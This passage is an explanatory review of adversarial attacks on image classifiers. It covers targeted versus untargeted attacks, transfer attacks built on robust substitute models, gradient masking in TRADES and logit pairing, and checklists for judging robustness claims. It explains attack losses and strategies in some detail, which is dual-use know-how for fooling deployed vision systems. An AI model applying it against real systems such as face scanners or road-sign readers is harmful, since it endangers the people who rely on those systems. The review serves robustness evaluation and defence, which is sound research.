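They also tested targeted attacks on the same model with an ℓ∞ budget of 0.06, nearly twice the usual one. The best attack left an "accuracy" of 37.6%. Given how they define success, this should mean it reached the target on about 62% of images. That is far above the ranges calculated here, but the larger budget rules out a direct comparison.

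In theory, adversarial training could remove nearly all of these errors. *Adversarial Training Can Provably Improve Robustness* (2024) studies artificial images in which each class has strong features, much larger than the attack budget, and fragile features, no larger than the budget. An ordinary network learns mainly the fragile features. An attacker who knows nothing about the network can then erase the true class's fragile pattern and add that of another class picked at random. Adversarial training stops the network from learning the fragile features any further while it continues to learn the strong ones, until almost no image is vulnerable. Real robust networks still fail on many photographs, so the features they rely on evidently don't divide so neatly into strong and fragile.

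### Why similar classes are easier targets

Schwinn, Raab and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring misclassifications of robust neural networks to enhance adversarial attacks*, separately attacked 19 robust CIFAR-10 networks. The attacks failed against every network on 3,298 of the 10,000 test images and succeeded against every network on 2,423, even though the networks were trained with different methods.

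The networks mostly confused pairs of classes in both directions. They labelled cats as dogs and dogs as cats, and did the same with cars and trucks. The confusion between other pairs, such as planes and ships, probably came more from similar backgrounds. Some of the images that fooled every network look odd even to a person, such as a seaplane that the networks labelled as a ship.

Errors were also concentrated in a small share of class pairs on datasets with more classes. Only 17% of the possible combinations of true and predicted class occurred on CIFAR-100, and 1.4% on ImageNet. If the attacks had spread their errors as widely as possible, the shares would have been 100% on CIFAR-100 and 7.2% on ImageNet.

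A simple approximation explains why some targets are so much easier than others. To reach target t, the attacker must at least raise its logit above that of the correct class, y. Over short distances, the ℓ∞ budget this takes is about

[z(x, y) − z(x, t)] / ‖∇z(x, y) − ∇z(x, t)‖₁

The numerator is the correct class's lead over the target, and the denominator is how quickly the attacker can reduce that lead. Suppose that, for an image of a cat, a network gives "cat" a lead of 1.5 over "dog" and 6 over "truck", and the denominator is 60 for both. The attacker then needs a budget of 0.025 (6.4/255) to reach "dog" and 0.1 (25.5/255) to reach "truck", so a budget of 8/255 is enough to reach "dog" but not "truck".

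Adversarial training can help by shrinking the denominator, so the logits change more slowly. This works less well for similar classes. Cats and dogs share fur, ears and four legs, so a network has to tell them apart by finer details, many of which a small change can alter. A cat and a truck differ in far more ways, and the attacker would have to overcome all of them within the same budget.

Untargeted attacks favour similar classes too. The gradient of the cross-entropy loss is

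∇L(x, y) = the sum over wrong classes j of p(j) · ∇[z(x, j) − z(x, y)]

where p(j) is the probability the network gives to class j. Each wrong class pulls the image towards itself, with a strength that depends on how probable the network already thinks it is. In the example, "dog" is e^4.5, or about 90, times as probable as "truck", so its pull has about 90 times the weight. As the attack raises the probability of "dog", that pull grows stronger still.

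Hou, Han and Li (2023), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness with Self-Paced Hard-Class Pair Reweighting*, derive a simplified version of this formula and conclude that similar classes act as "virtual targets" of each other. When they attacked their baseline CIFAR-10 network without specifying a target, it classified almost half of the dogs as cats and over 40% of the cats as dogs. When they trained a network with extra weight on telling similar classes apart, the share of dogs classified as cats fell, but only to 30.6%.

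These counts show which classes untargeted attacks ended up in, so they don't rule out that an attacker could have forced other classes. For example, an image that an untargeted attack turned into "dog" might have been classified as "deer" if the attacker had targeted that label.

### What the average hides

Robust accuracy also varies greatly between classes. Tian, Kuang and colleagues (2021), in *Analysis and Applications of Class-wise Robustness in Adversarial Training*, measured it under PGD for several robust CIFAR-10 models, including these two:

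| Class | Mądry and colleagues | TRADES |
|---|---|---|
| Airplane | 63.8% | 67.8% |
| Automobile | 71.6% | 80.6% |
| Bird | 39.1% | 37.8% |
| Cat | 25.3% | 29.4% |
| Deer | 36.7% | 40.6% |
| Dog | 38.6% | 43.9% |
| Frog | 57.4% | 59.3% |
| Horse | 59.5% | 66.9% |
| Ship | 63.1% | 71.8% |
| Truck | 66.8% | 65.6% |
| All classes | 52.1% | 56.3% |

TRADES raises the average by about four points, but automobiles gain nine while birds and trucks lose about one each. The gap between the most and least robust classes grows from 46 points to 51. On ImageNet, Tian and colleagues found gaps of up to 80 points between classes.

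In *Robustness May Be at Odds with Fairness*, Benz, Zhang and colleagues (2020) found these differences between classes in ordinary networks too, even when each class had the same number of training images. Adversarial training tended to widen them. The researchers warn that average robustness can give a false sense of security.

A stronger attack can also reduce accuracy most on the weak classes. Tian and colleagues modified PGD by rescaling the network's outputs, which lowered the TRADES model's overall accuracy by 1.7 points. Accuracy fell by 5.0 points on deer and 3.2 on cats, but by only 0.6 on automobiles. The table's figures for the vulnerable classes are therefore probably too optimistic by more than the average drop suggests.

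The average over targets hides just as much. Suppose an attacker can make a model classify 45% of cat images as dogs, but only 1% as each of the other eight classes. An attack with a random target then succeeds about 6% of the time, while one that targets "dog" succeeds 45% of the time. At the other extreme, Tian and colleagues found that almost no dog images were misclassified as trucks on STL-10, whose classes are much like those of CIFAR-10.

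### When does the particular wrong label matter?

An attacker who only wants the system to miss something can use any wrong label. For example, someone who wants to avoid recognition by a camera doesn't care whose name the system gives instead. But someone trying to open a door controlled by a face scanner needs the scanner to identify them as a person with access.

Many untargeted successes are fairly harmless by this standard. In *Evaluating Adversarial Attacks on ImageNet*, Ozbulak, Van Messem and colleagues (2021) studied 289,244 attacked images that fooled an ordinary network other than the one used to make them. The fooled network put about 71% of them in one of the five classes it had ranked highest for the original image. It classified about 84% of the attacked pictures of dogs and related animals as another kind of canine. Ozbulak and colleagues ask whether mistaking one brown dog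 breed for another should count as much as misreading a road sign and causing an accident.

But similar images can require very different actions. Two speed-limit signs may differ in a single digit, and an attacker could cause a harmful error between them as easily as a harmless one between two dog breeds. A low success rate for random targets is therefore reassuring only if the dangerous confusions are between classes that look very different. An attacker who can choose which image to alter can also pick one already close to the desired class.

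### Changes that training didn't cover

The results so far mostly concern attacks within the budget and norm used in training, and robustness can fall quickly outside them. *Defense That Attacks* (Awad, Mohamed and Gomaa, 2025) trained 36 ImageNet networks with a budget of 2/255 and attacked them with larger budgets. One of the networks, a DenseNet-121, had 63.5% clean accuracy. Its accuracy under PGD was 33.3% at 2/255, 13.3% at 4/255 and 8.1% at 5/255.

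Such a fall can be unavoidable at very large budgets. *On the Geometry of Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that the accuracy of an MNIST model trained at a budget of 0.3 dropped to 0% when the budget rose to 0.5. A budget of 0.5 lets an attacker turn every pixel of every digit the same grey, so no classifier could be robust. The attack didn't go that far, and a simple method that compares each image with its nearest training examples still classified 78% of the same attacked images correctly, so most of them contained enough information to identify the digit.

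Changing the norm can lower accuracy as much as raising the budget. In *Adversarial Training and Robustness for Multiple Perturbations*, Tramèr and Boneh (2019) trained a CIFAR-10 model against ℓ∞ changes of up to 4 brightness levels per value. The model kept 71.0% accuracy under those attacks. Its accuracy fell to 16.4% when the attacker could choose, for each image, between an ℓ∞ change and an ℓ1 change, whose budget limits the sum of the changes to all values.

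The ℓ1 budget was 2,000 levels in total, much less than the 12,288 that an ℓ∞ attacker uses by moving all 3,072 values by 4 levels. But the ℓ1 attacker can concentrate the change in a few values, for example by moving seven of them from 0 to 255. Training against changes of up to 4 levels per value doesn't prepare the model for changes this large.

Accuracy fell further, to 8.7%, when the attacker could choose between the ℓ∞ change and a rotation of up to 30 degrees combined with a shift of up to three pixels. Rotating and shifting a picture changes most pixel values by far more than 4 levels, but the picture still shows the same object.

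Training on both kinds of attack recovers most of the loss. Tramèr and Boneh's best models reached 61.1% accuracy when the attacker could choose between ℓ∞ and ℓ1 changes, and 65.7% when the choice was between ℓ∞ and spatial changes. They were still a few points less accurate than separate models that each faced only the attack they had trained on. Combining a smaller rotation with a smaller ℓ∞ change lowered the 65.7% to 56.0%, so training on the two kinds of change separately didn't fully protect against mixtures of them.

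For the artificial data of Tsipras and colleagues, Tramèr and Boneh also prove that no training method can remove the conflict between these two norms. In the earlier example with 10,000 weak features, an ℓ∞ change of 0.06 reverses all the weak features but can't flip the strong one. An ℓ1 change of 2 can flip the strong feature from +1 to −1, but cancelling the weak signals would take a total change of about 300. Whichever features a classifier relies on, one of the two attackers can defeat it. Averaged over both attacks, every classifier is wrong at least half the time, so none does better than always giving the same answer.

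*How Much Do ℓ1 Attacks Need Concentrated Perturbations?* (Shirian, Vadaei and Hemmat, 2026) suggests that ℓ1 attacks on ordinary networks usually don't depend on a few glaring pixels, which would be easy to notice or filter out. When no single value could change by more than 32/255, the attacks kept a median of 97% of their success by spreading the change over more pixels. Results varied more on adversarially trained networks, as one would expect, because a tight limit on each value makes the attack more like the ℓ∞ changes that many of these networks were trained to resist.

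All of these experiments count any wrong label as a success, so they don't show how often an attacker could force a particular one. But every additional image they flip has at least one more label that an attacker can reach. Brendel and colleagues' results imply a 62% targeted success rate at nearly twice the usual budget, which suggests that the number of reachable labels also grows quickly.

### Why robust models help attackers fool other models

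Transfer attacks, which an attacker builds on a substitute model and then uses against another network, are much harder when the attacker chooses the label. An untargeted attack works if the other network makes any mistake, but a targeted attack works only if that network makes the same mistake as the substitute. Adversarially trained networks are unusually good substitutes. An early example is the TRADES model that Zhang and colleagues credit for the winning targeted attack in the 2018 Adversarial Vision Challenge.

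Springer, Mitchell and Kenyon (2021), in *A Little Robustness Goes a Long Way*, measured the effect on 1,000 ImageNet images, each with a randomly assigned target label. They created the attacks using versions of ResNet-50 trained with different ℓ2 budgets, allowing changes of up to 16/255, and then tested them on other networks. The table shows how often the other network gave the target label. CLIP is a model trained to match images with text.

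| Network under attack | Ordinary substitute | Substitute trained at 0.1 | Substitute trained at 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16 | 40.0% | 78.8% | 62.4% |
| ResNet-50, version 2 | 15.3% | 64.5% | 59.5% |
| DenseNet-121 | 77.9% | 84.0% | 67.0% |
| ViT (a vision transformer) | 3.9% | 33.4% | 36.0% |
| CLIP | 0.4% | 11.2% | 26.7% |

A slightly robust substitute raised targeted success on every network. The relative increase was by far the largest on the two transformers, where attacks from an ordinary substitute had almost never worked. More robustness didn't always help, and success on the three convolutional networks fell when the training budget rose from 0.1 to 1.

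Springer and colleagues attribute both findings to the features that networks share. An ordinary network relies partly on fragile patterns of its own, so an attack that exploits them may not affect another network. A slightly robust network is insensitive to the most fragile patterns and uses features that overlap with those of many other networks. A very robust network is also insensitive to patterns that ordinary networks use, so attacks made on it leave those patterns unchanged. *Adversarial Perturbations Are Not So Weird* (2021) had similarly concluded that robust features are more universal than fragile ones.

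To test this explanation, Springer and colleagues made attacks that imitated a network's internal features as well as its output. These features carried over to other networks much better when the substitute network was slightly robust than when it was ordinary or very robust. This result supports the explanation more strongly than the success rates alone, which a few especially vulnerable features could have produced.

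Adversarially trained networks are vulnerable to these attacks too. Attacks built on ordinary substitute models hardly ever made them output the chosen label, but attacks succeeded substantially more often as the substitute became more robust. These attacks changed the inputs by more than the networks were trained to resist, so the results don't show that the networks fail against changes within that limit.

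Awad and colleagues studied the same effect in December 2025 with untargeted attacks. They made attacks of up to 16/255 on small networks and tried them on larger ones, with these average accuracies:

| Substitute | Accuracy of robust networks | Accuracy of ordinary networks |
|---|---|---|
| Adversarially trained | 13.16% | 26.58% |
| Ordinary | 48.09% | 32.88% |

Robust networks resisted attacks crafted on ordinary substitutes fairly well but did badly against attacks crafted on other robust networks. Low accuracy is expected at a budget of 16/255, which is eight times what the networks had trained for. The 35-point difference between the two kinds of substitute is more informative, because both attacks had the same budget.

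Awad and colleagues propose that adversarial training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of an image. They mapped which pixels in an ostrich image influenced a robust network and an ordinary version of it. The robust version relied on the head, body and legs, and the ordinary one on feather texture and background. An attack that changes the features one robust network uses to recognize a head should then also affect other networks that rely on heads. The maps illustrate this idea but don't test it, because the researchers didn't alter those features separately and measure the effect. Such changes may also alter what people see, in which case some of the transferred errors would be reasonable answers.

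Keeping a model's weights secret protects it less once good robust models are public. Springer and colleagues didn't have to train any substitutes, because they used robust ImageNet networks that other researchers had released.

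## Why do targeted attacks find failures that untargeted attacks miss?

Running a targeted attack on each wrong class in turn usually breaks more images than a single untargeted attack, even though the untargeted attack has the easier goal of producing any wrong label. An untargeted search can use all its steps moving toward a class it can't reach. In these tests, the target only guides the search, and the evaluator counts an image as broken if any run ends in any wrong label.

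### A search that follows the wrong rival

In an example with invented numbers, a network gives the true class a lead of 1.0 over class A and 2.0 over class B. Each step of 1/255 can reduce one of these leads but not both, and the perturbation budget is 8/255.

| | Class A | Class B |
|---|---|---|
| Lead at the start | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| Reduction per step | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Steps needed to overtake the true class | more than 10 | 7 |
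| Lead after eight steps towards this class | 0.2 | −0.4 |

Of the wrong classes A and B, only B can overtake the correct class within the allowed perturbation. Many untargeted attacks maximise the margin loss, which is the highest wrong logit minus the correct one. A has the highest wrong logit at the start, and each step raises it further relative to the correct one, so the attack never switches to B. It stops with the correct logit still 0.2 above A's, and the evaluator records the image as robust. An attack aimed at B succeeds on the seventh step.

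Cross-entropy partly accounts for B because it weights each rival by its probability. A is about 2.7 times as probable as B here, but the lead over B shrinks three times as fast as the lead over A, so cross-entropy would narrowly favour B. If B had started 2.2 behind, an attack could still have reached it, but cross-entropy would have favoured A.

Restarting an untargeted attack from random points helps, but not reliably. Gowal, Uesato and colleagues (2019), in *An Alternative Surrogate Loss for PGD-based Adversarial Testing*, generated a million random linear classifiers with three classes. On inputs that a permitted change could cause to be misclassified, an untargeted attack with two random starts succeeded 96.16% of the time. The success rate fell to 92.39% when only one of the two wrong classes was reachable. Good defences leave few classes within reach, so untargeted attacks are most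 likely to miss failures in well-defended models, which most need careful testing.

For a linear model, running one targeted attack per wrong class always finds the best attack. The correct class's lead over any single wrong class changes at a constant rate, so following the gradient minimizes that lead from any starting point. The untargeted margin loss switches between wrong classes and can have a separate peak for each, so an attack can stop at a lower peak. Gowal and colleagues found that adversarially trained CIFAR-10 networks are close to linear around test images, but that the MNIST network of Mądry and colleagues is not. On that MNIST network, untargeted PGD did slightly better than targeted PGD for the same amount of computation, leaving 88.21% accuracy compared with 88.43%. Croce and Hein similarly found that targeting nine classes made their version of PGD stronger in 35 of 36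 comparisons on CIFAR and ImageNet models, but usually weaker on MNIST.

### The losses behind the targeted attacks

The multi-targeted attack of Gowal and colleagues is PGD with a loss that changes at each restart. Writing z_y for the logit of the correct class and z_t for that of the target, it maximises

z_t − z_y

and moves on to the next wrong class t each time. AutoAttack's targeted version of PGD divides this difference by another, in what Croce and Hein call the targeted Difference of Logits Ratio:

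Targeted DLR = −(z_y − z_t) / (z₁ − (z₃ + z₄)/2)

where z₁, z₃ and z₄ are the largest, third-largest and fourth-largest logits. If the logits are cat 5, dog 4, deer 2 and truck 1, the loss for turning a cat into a deer is −3/3.5, or about −0.86. The untargeted version replaces z_t with the highest wrong logit and divides by z₁ − z₃. That denominator wouldn't work for a target in third place, because it would equal the numerator and fix the loss at −1.

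Dividing makes the loss independent of the scale of the logits. Multiplying every logit by 100 doesn't change a network's predictions, but it can push the network's confidence so close to 100% that the cross-entropy gradient rounds to zero. One defence kept 79.67% accuracy under AutoAttack's cross-entropy attack but 40.22% under the full set of attacks. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) reports the same rounding problem in classifiers trained on voting data.

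Very small logits also weaken attacks. Schwinn and colleagues tested a defence whose logits were so close to zero that the loss barely changed from step to step. Its accuracy was 52.34% under a cross-entropy attack but dropped to 18.29% once they rescaled the logits. They then switched to a different loss and added random noise to the outputs, which pushes the attack towards a wider range of classes, and accuracy fell to 7.54%.

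AutoAttack targets only the nine wrong classes with the highest logits, but in the example above, the class with the lower logit was the reachable one. In *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024) instead rank targets by the correct class's lead over each one, divided by how fast that lead can shrink. On two ImageNet images that AutoAttack failed to break, the classes they reached ranked 18th and 52nd by logit. Such cases are rare, and across nine robust models the new ranking lowered robust accuracy by at most 0.07 points.

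### Measuring the original TRADES model again

Researchers have attacked the released TRADES model for CIFAR-10 for years, so its results show how much targeting matters on a fixed network. The figures below come from Croce and Hein, Gowal and colleagues, and the leaderboard kept by Zhang and colleagues. All are for a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the model's clean accuracy is 84.92%.

| Attack | Search | Robust accuracy |
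|---|---|---|
| PGD, 20 steps | Untargeted | 56.61% |
| PGD, 1,000 steps | Untargeted | 56.43% |
| AutoPGD, cross-entropy | Untargeted | 55.28% |
| AutoPGD, DLR, five restarts | Untargeted | 54.04% |
| Tuned PGD, 180 restarts of 1,000 steps | Untargeted | 53.70% |
| AutoPGD, targeted DLR | Nine targets | 53.10% |
| AutoAttack | Mixed | 53.08% |
| Multi-targeted PGD | Nine targets | 53.07% |
| Strongest leaderboard entry | Not stated | 52.92% |

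Most of the fall in robust accuracy, 2.91 points, came from tuning the untargeted attack's step size, loss and number of restarts. Targeting each class, with the same 180,000 gradient steps per image, lowered accuracy by another 0.63 points, or 63 of the 10,000 test images. The larger benefit of targeting is that it needs much less computation. AutoAttack's targeted PGD finds more failures with 900 steps per image than the untargeted attack does with 180,000.

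The difference is larger on some other models. In Croce and Hein's comparison, switching from the untargeted to the targeted DLR loss lowered one defence's robust accuracy from 48.41% to 35.93%.

A well-chosen untargeted loss can close most of the gap. In *Towards Million-Scale Adversarial Robustness Evaluation With Stronger Individual Attacks*, Xie, Zheng and colleagues (2024) use a loss based on the difference between two probabilities instead of two logits. Their single attack came within 0.4 points of AutoAttack on 29 leading RobustBench models. When they paired it with each of 16 other attacks on CIFAR-10 models, a multi-targeted attack helped most, by up to 0.52 points. Ordinary PGD with cross-entropy remains a poor substitute, leaving a leading CIFAR-100 model with 48.19% accuracy, compared with 42.68% under AutoAttack.

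### Gradient masking in TRADES training

TRADES training rewards the network whenever the training attack fails to move its predictions. The network may have become stable, or its loss may have become so jagged that the gradients no longer lead the attack to changes that exist. Li, Liang and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Overestimation and Instability in TRADES*, found that chance can decide between the two. They trained ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100 twice with 1/λ = 3, changing only the random seed:

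| Run | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | Square Attack | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular | 53.63% | 24.41% | 24.26% | 20.27% |
| Masked | 55.93% | 28.72% | 12.15% | 10.42% |

The masked run has higher accuracy on clean images and under PGD, so anyone choosing between the two on those figures would pick the network that is about half as robust. Although Square Attack uses no gradients, it exposes the problem by lowering accuracy more than 16 points further than PGD does.

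Li and colleagues counted a run as masked if Square Attack beat PGD by at least 8 points. With a constant learning rate of 0.1 on CIFAR-100, masking occurred in all 30 runs at 1/λ = 1, in 17 of 30 at 1/λ = 3, and in 1 of 30 at 1/λ = 6. Smaller batches made masking more likely. On CIFAR-10, it occurred in 1 of 18 runs, at 1/λ = 1. When they lowered the learning rate during training, as most researchers do, all three CIFAR-100 runs at 1/λ = 1 were masked, but none of the six at higher values were.

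The original TRADES model was trained on CIFAR-10 with 1/λ = 6, a setting where gradient masking seems to be rare. Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, leaves the model with 59.43% accuracy, more than any of AutoAttack's white-box attacks do, so the model shows no sign of masking. Masking is a greater risk in papers that use TRADES as a baseline on harder datasets with a low 1/λ and report only PGD results.

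Masking also leaves traces during training. In some epochs, the masked network classified attacked training images more accurately than clean ones. Li and colleagues also track a quantity called the first-order stationary condition (FOSC), which measures how much improvement an attack has left unused:

FOSC = ε‖∇L(x′)‖₁ − (x′ − x)·∇L(x′)

The first term of FOSC is the largest rise in loss that the gradient at the attacked image x′ predicts for any permitted change. The second is the rise it predicts for the change the attack made. FOSC is zero if the attack has gone as far as it can in the direction the gradient indicates, and it rises sharply when gradient masking begins.

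Some runs recovered by themselves after one unusually large update. Li and colleagues imitate this by adding random noise to the first ten batches of the next epoch whenever FOSC passes a threshold. With this noise, average accuracy under AutoAttack rose from 12.92% in the masked runs to 19.99%, almost the same as in regular runs.

Other training methods can also mask gradients. *Guidance Through Surrogate* (2022) traces inflated PGD scores in some adversarially trained networks to label smoothing, which changes each training label to give the other classes a small probability.

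### Adversarial logit pairing

*Adversarial Logit Pairing* (2018) introduced a method closely related to TRADES. Its loss is the ordinary loss on clean images plus a penalty on the distance between the clean and attacked logits. The paper reported 27.9% accuracy on ImageNet under targeted attacks of up to 16/255, compared with 1.5% for the method of Mądry and colleagues.

Within months, *Evaluating and Understanding the Robustness of Adversarial Logit Pairing* (Engstrom, Ilyas and Athalye, 2018) reported attacks on the released network at the same budget. When the attacks used random targets, the network gave the correct label for 0.6% of images and the attacker's chosen label for 98.6%. Untargeted attacks reduced its accuracy to 0.1%. Neither attack needed a new technique. Raising the number of PGD steps in the developers' own evaluation code from 20 to 100 already lowered accuracy significantly,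 and the final attack ran for up to 1,000 steps. The loss around test images was bumpier than in an ordinary network, so the attack took longer to succeed.

The developers accepted this result but replied that the published figure came from other models, which they had not released. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, also point out that the network Engstrom and colleagues tested had used only clean images in its classification loss, whereas the original paper mainly recommended mixing in attacked ones. They tested a wider range of models:

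- A second released network, fine-tuned on Tiny ImageNet, fell from 31.8% to 3.6% under random targets when they used larger steps, more of them and 100 restarts.
- Adding logit pairing to full adversarial training on Tiny ImageNet raised robust accuracy from 16.3% to 16.5% and lowered clean accuracy from 41.2% to 37.0%.
- Logit squeezing, a cheaper method from the same paper that penalises large logits, fell from 70.6% to 5.0% on MNIST after 10,000 restarts.

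On MNIST, networks trained with adversarial logit pairing kept more than 85% accuracy under the same attack, so the method can give real robustness. But most of its reported advantage over adversarial training appeared only because the attacks used to test it were weak.

Li and colleagues argue that TRADES's resemblance to logit pairing is a reason to distrust it. However, years of stronger attacks have lowered the main TRADES model's accuracy under attack by less than four points, which is good evidence against distrusting TRADES in general.

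### Why random-target scores aren't comparable

The logit pairing paper claimed resistance only to targeted attacks, which Engstrom and colleagues call a weaker claim than resistance to untargeted ones. On ImageNet, the gap between targeted and untargeted robustness can be far wider than in the earlier CIFAR-10 estimates. If an attacker could reach only five of the 999 wrong classes for each image, the model would resist 99.5% of attacks with random targets but have a robust accuracy of 0%.

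Testing with random targets can change which of two models looks better. An ImageNet network with added denoising layers had been more robust than a plain one under random targets, but Gowal and colleagues found the two about equally robust under their multi-targeted attack. They suggest that denoising reduces the number of wrong classes an attack can reach. That would make it harder to force a particular wrong label without making it harder to cause some error.

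This also explains some apparent disagreement about which kind of attack is stronger. *Target Training Does Adversarial Training Without Adversarial Samples* (Lindqvist, 2021) reports that targeted attacks are much weaker than untargeted ones, but its targeted attacks used one random target for each image instead of trying every target.

### What to check in a robustness claim

A reader should expect a claim of robustness to come with the norm, the budget and a description of what the attacker knows, and then look for the following:

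- **Targets.** The evaluation includes runs aimed at many wrong classes and counts any wrong answer as a success. If it uses random targets, it reports an untargeted score as well.
- **Convergence.** More steps and more restarts no longer lower accuracy much, and the evaluators tried several step sizes.
- **More than one loss.** *Alternating Objectives Generates Stronger PGD-Based Adversarial Attacks* (2022) found no single loss that was reliable on every model.
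- **Signs of masking.** *Gradient Masking and the Underestimated Robustness Threats of Differential Privacy* (2021) lists several tests. Attacks with many steps should beat single-step ones, gradient-based attacks should beat gradient-free ones, larger budgets should cause more errors, and an unlimited budget should break every image.
- **Repeated training.** The authors trained the model with several seeds and ran AutoAttack, or something at least as strong, on each network.
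- **A tailored attack.** If the defence adds anything at test time, someone has designed an attack that takes it into account.

Automated screening can direct this effort to the models that need it most. *Auto-ART* (2026) combines three signals, including FOSC and the gap between white-box and black-box attacks, and reports that together they detect masking better than any one alone. *Beyond Attack-Based Accuracy* (Wang, Luo and colleagues, 2026) measures how well a model's gradients line up with the visible structure of an image, without running any attacks. Its score ranks pairs of models in the same order as PGD or AutoAttack about 84% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The score is useful for deciding which models to test first, but it doesn't estimate how many images an attacker could make a model misclassify.

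## Can people see the perturbations that fool a robust model?

People who are looking for changes notice most perturbations of 8/255, and perturbations made with a robust model often contain recognisable pieces of another object. Some also make people report the wrong class. Each effect needs its own experiment, because people can notice a change without recognising anything in it, and those who do recognise part of another object may not change their answer. Perturbations that people can see can still do harm. A model whose mistakes look sensible to people may also classify other images quite differently from the way people do.

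### Noticing a change

Redgrave and Czajka, who developed the training method that protects informative pixels, also surveyed 330 people, who judged whether 224×224-pixel photographs of birds contained an adversarial change. Each person saw ten photographs in five versions, the original and one each with attacks of 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255, for a total of 50 pictures.

Participants almost always missed the smallest changes, but they detected a majority of those at 4/255 and above, and more than 80% at 8/255. Although four fifths of the pictures contained an attack, the high rate at 8/255 can't come from participants answering "altered" every time, because they would then have detected the changes of 1/255 as well.

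The survey probably overstates how often people would notice an attack in ordinary life. Participants knew what to look for because the instructions included examples at 8/255 and 1/255. They also saw several versions of the same photograph, which makes differences easier to spot. Someone who isn't expecting an attack might blame a slightly mottled sky on a poor camera.

Redgrave and Czajka's argument that small attacks matter most relies on a human operator spotting the large ones. This is reasonable when a person checks each image before the system acts, but the argument is weak for a filter that processes millions of uploads or a car that has to react within a fraction of a second. No one checks each image in those systems, so an attacker can use even an obvious perturbation if it fools the model.

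### Why robust models' perturbations resemble objects

Suppose an attacker ignores the perturbation budget and keeps changing a photograph to raise the score of one class. If the network was adversarially trained, the result resembles that class, whereas with an ordinary network it is usually a grainy version of the same photograph. Kaur, Cohen and Lipton (2019), in *Are Perceptually-Aligned Gradients a General Property of Robust Classifiers?*, found the same effect with randomized smoothing, a defence that combines a network's predictions on many noisy copies of an image. The effect is therefore not specific to adversarial training.

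Srinivas, Bordt and Lakkaraju (2023) offer a geometric explanation in *Which Models have Perceptually-Aligned Gradients?* Natural images fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel values, and the paper treats that part as a surface with far fewer dimensions than the whole space. A small change can move an image along the surface, towards other natural images, or off it, towards images that no camera would produce.

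In a toy example, images have two pixels, which are always equally bright in natural images. Suppose a model's gradient is (1, 0.8), the sum of (0.9, 0.9), which points along the surface of natural images, and (0.1, −0.1), which points off it. An attack that follows this gradient brightens both pixels by similar amounts, so the result still looks natural. A second model's gradient is (1, −0.6), the sum of (0.2, 0.2) and (0.8, −0.8). Following it brightens one pixel and darkens the other, which looks like noise. The off-surface part makes up about 1% of the first gradient's squared length and 94% of the second's.

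Srinivas and colleagues prove that this share also measures how robust the model is to off-surface noise. A small random change u alters the model's output f by about ∇f · u, and the average square of this is proportional to ‖∇f‖². The same holds for the off-surface part of u and the off-surface part of the gradient. As the noise shrinks, therefore,

(average squared response to off-surface noise) / (average squared response to all noise) = ‖off-surface part of ∇f‖² / ‖∇f‖²

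So a model has natural-looking gradients exactly when it mostly ignores off-surface changes.

Robust training penalises sensitivity in every direction, so it is less obvious why it would produce such a model. They argue that a classifier needs some sensitivity along the surface to tell a cat from a dog. It can lose its off-surface sensitivity without making more mistakes on natural images, so training removes that first. They show this for linear models but don't have a rigorous proof for deep networks.

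Moving along the surface could also mean changing the lawn behind the dog. Srinivas and colleagues prove that the gradients of the Bayes classifier highlight only the parts of an image that carry information about the label. To see whether robust networks behave similarly, they added the letter A to MNIST digits as a distraction. Even an ordinary network was less sensitive to noise on the letter than to noise on the digit, and the difference was much larger for a robust network.

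They also trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10 at many levels of robustness and compared their gradients with those of a diffusion model, which point towards more typical images of a class. As robustness increased, the networks' gradients first grew more similar to the diffusion model's, then less similar. Past that turning point, the networks were losing their sensitivity to changes along the surface as well, and accuracy fell steeply. Srinivas and colleagues call this excessive robustness, and it resembles the excessive invariance that Tramèr and colleagues found on MNIST. The experiment used a software measure of perceptual similarity instead of human viewers.

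### Recognisable perturbations are a poor measure of robustness

Robust networks tend to have gradients that people can recognise, and training for such gradients can also increase robustness. In *Do Perceptually Aligned Gradients Imply Robustness?*, Ganz, Kawar and Elad (2022) trained networks directly to have such gradients, and the networks became significantly more robust. But networks can have these gradients without being highly robust. *On the Benefits of Models with Perceptually-Aligned Gradients* (2020) reports them in networks that were trained against only small perturbations and had about the same clean accuracy as ordinary ones.

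The perturbations that fool a more robust model can be less recognisable. Helland and VanHoudnos (2021), in *On the Human-Recognizability Phenomenon of Adversarially Trained Deep Image Classifiers*, compared ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 by several methods. The TRADES network was slightly more robust than the one trained with Mądry and colleagues' method, but its perturbations seemed less recognisable.

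Helland and VanHoudnos base their explanation on the approximation that a small attack adds about ε‖∇L(x, y)‖₁ to the clean loss. Minimising the clean loss orients the decision boundary so that crossing it means moving towards another class. Minimising the added term smooths the loss, so an attack can follow the gradient a long way without getting stuck. They argue that recognisable perturbations need both effects. TRADES also combines a clean loss with a smoothing term, but the two are separate, their balance depends on 1/λ, and the smoothing term acts on the outputs for all classes at once. Helland and VanHoudnos suggest that TRADES may need more careful tuning to produce perturbations as recognisable as those from ordinary adversarial training.

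Two of their other networks are consistent with this explanation. One was trained with a method that smoothed it without orienting the boundary in this way, and most of its perturbations were hard to identify without knowing the target. The other was trained using TRADES with 1/λ raised from 6 to 10,000. It classified every image as a ship, and its perturbations were meaningless.

The comparison between TRADES and ordinary adversarial training is weak evidence, though, because Helland and VanHoudnos judged the images by eye and trained only one network per method, for only 15 epochs. Their attacks started from random noise and ran for 2,048 steps with no limit on the size of the perturbation, so the images show where each network's gradients eventually lead. That may differ from what people can see in a change of 8/255.

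Attacks aimed at "horse" often produced a rider too, reflecting the CIFAR-10 training images, in which about a fifth of the horses have one. Helland and VanHoudnos point out that revealing features of the training data in this way could be a privacy problem for a robust model trained on sensitive images.

### Do people change their answer?

A perturbation can resemble a frog without making people answer "frog". In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) tested this with photographs from nine categories: dog, cat, frog, turtle, bird, primate, fish, crab and insect. They made the perturbations with an ordinary ResNet-50 and three adversarially trained ones, with ℓ2 training budgets of 1, 3 and 10. For each photograph and model, they ran one untargeted attack and eight targeted attacks, one towards each wrong category.

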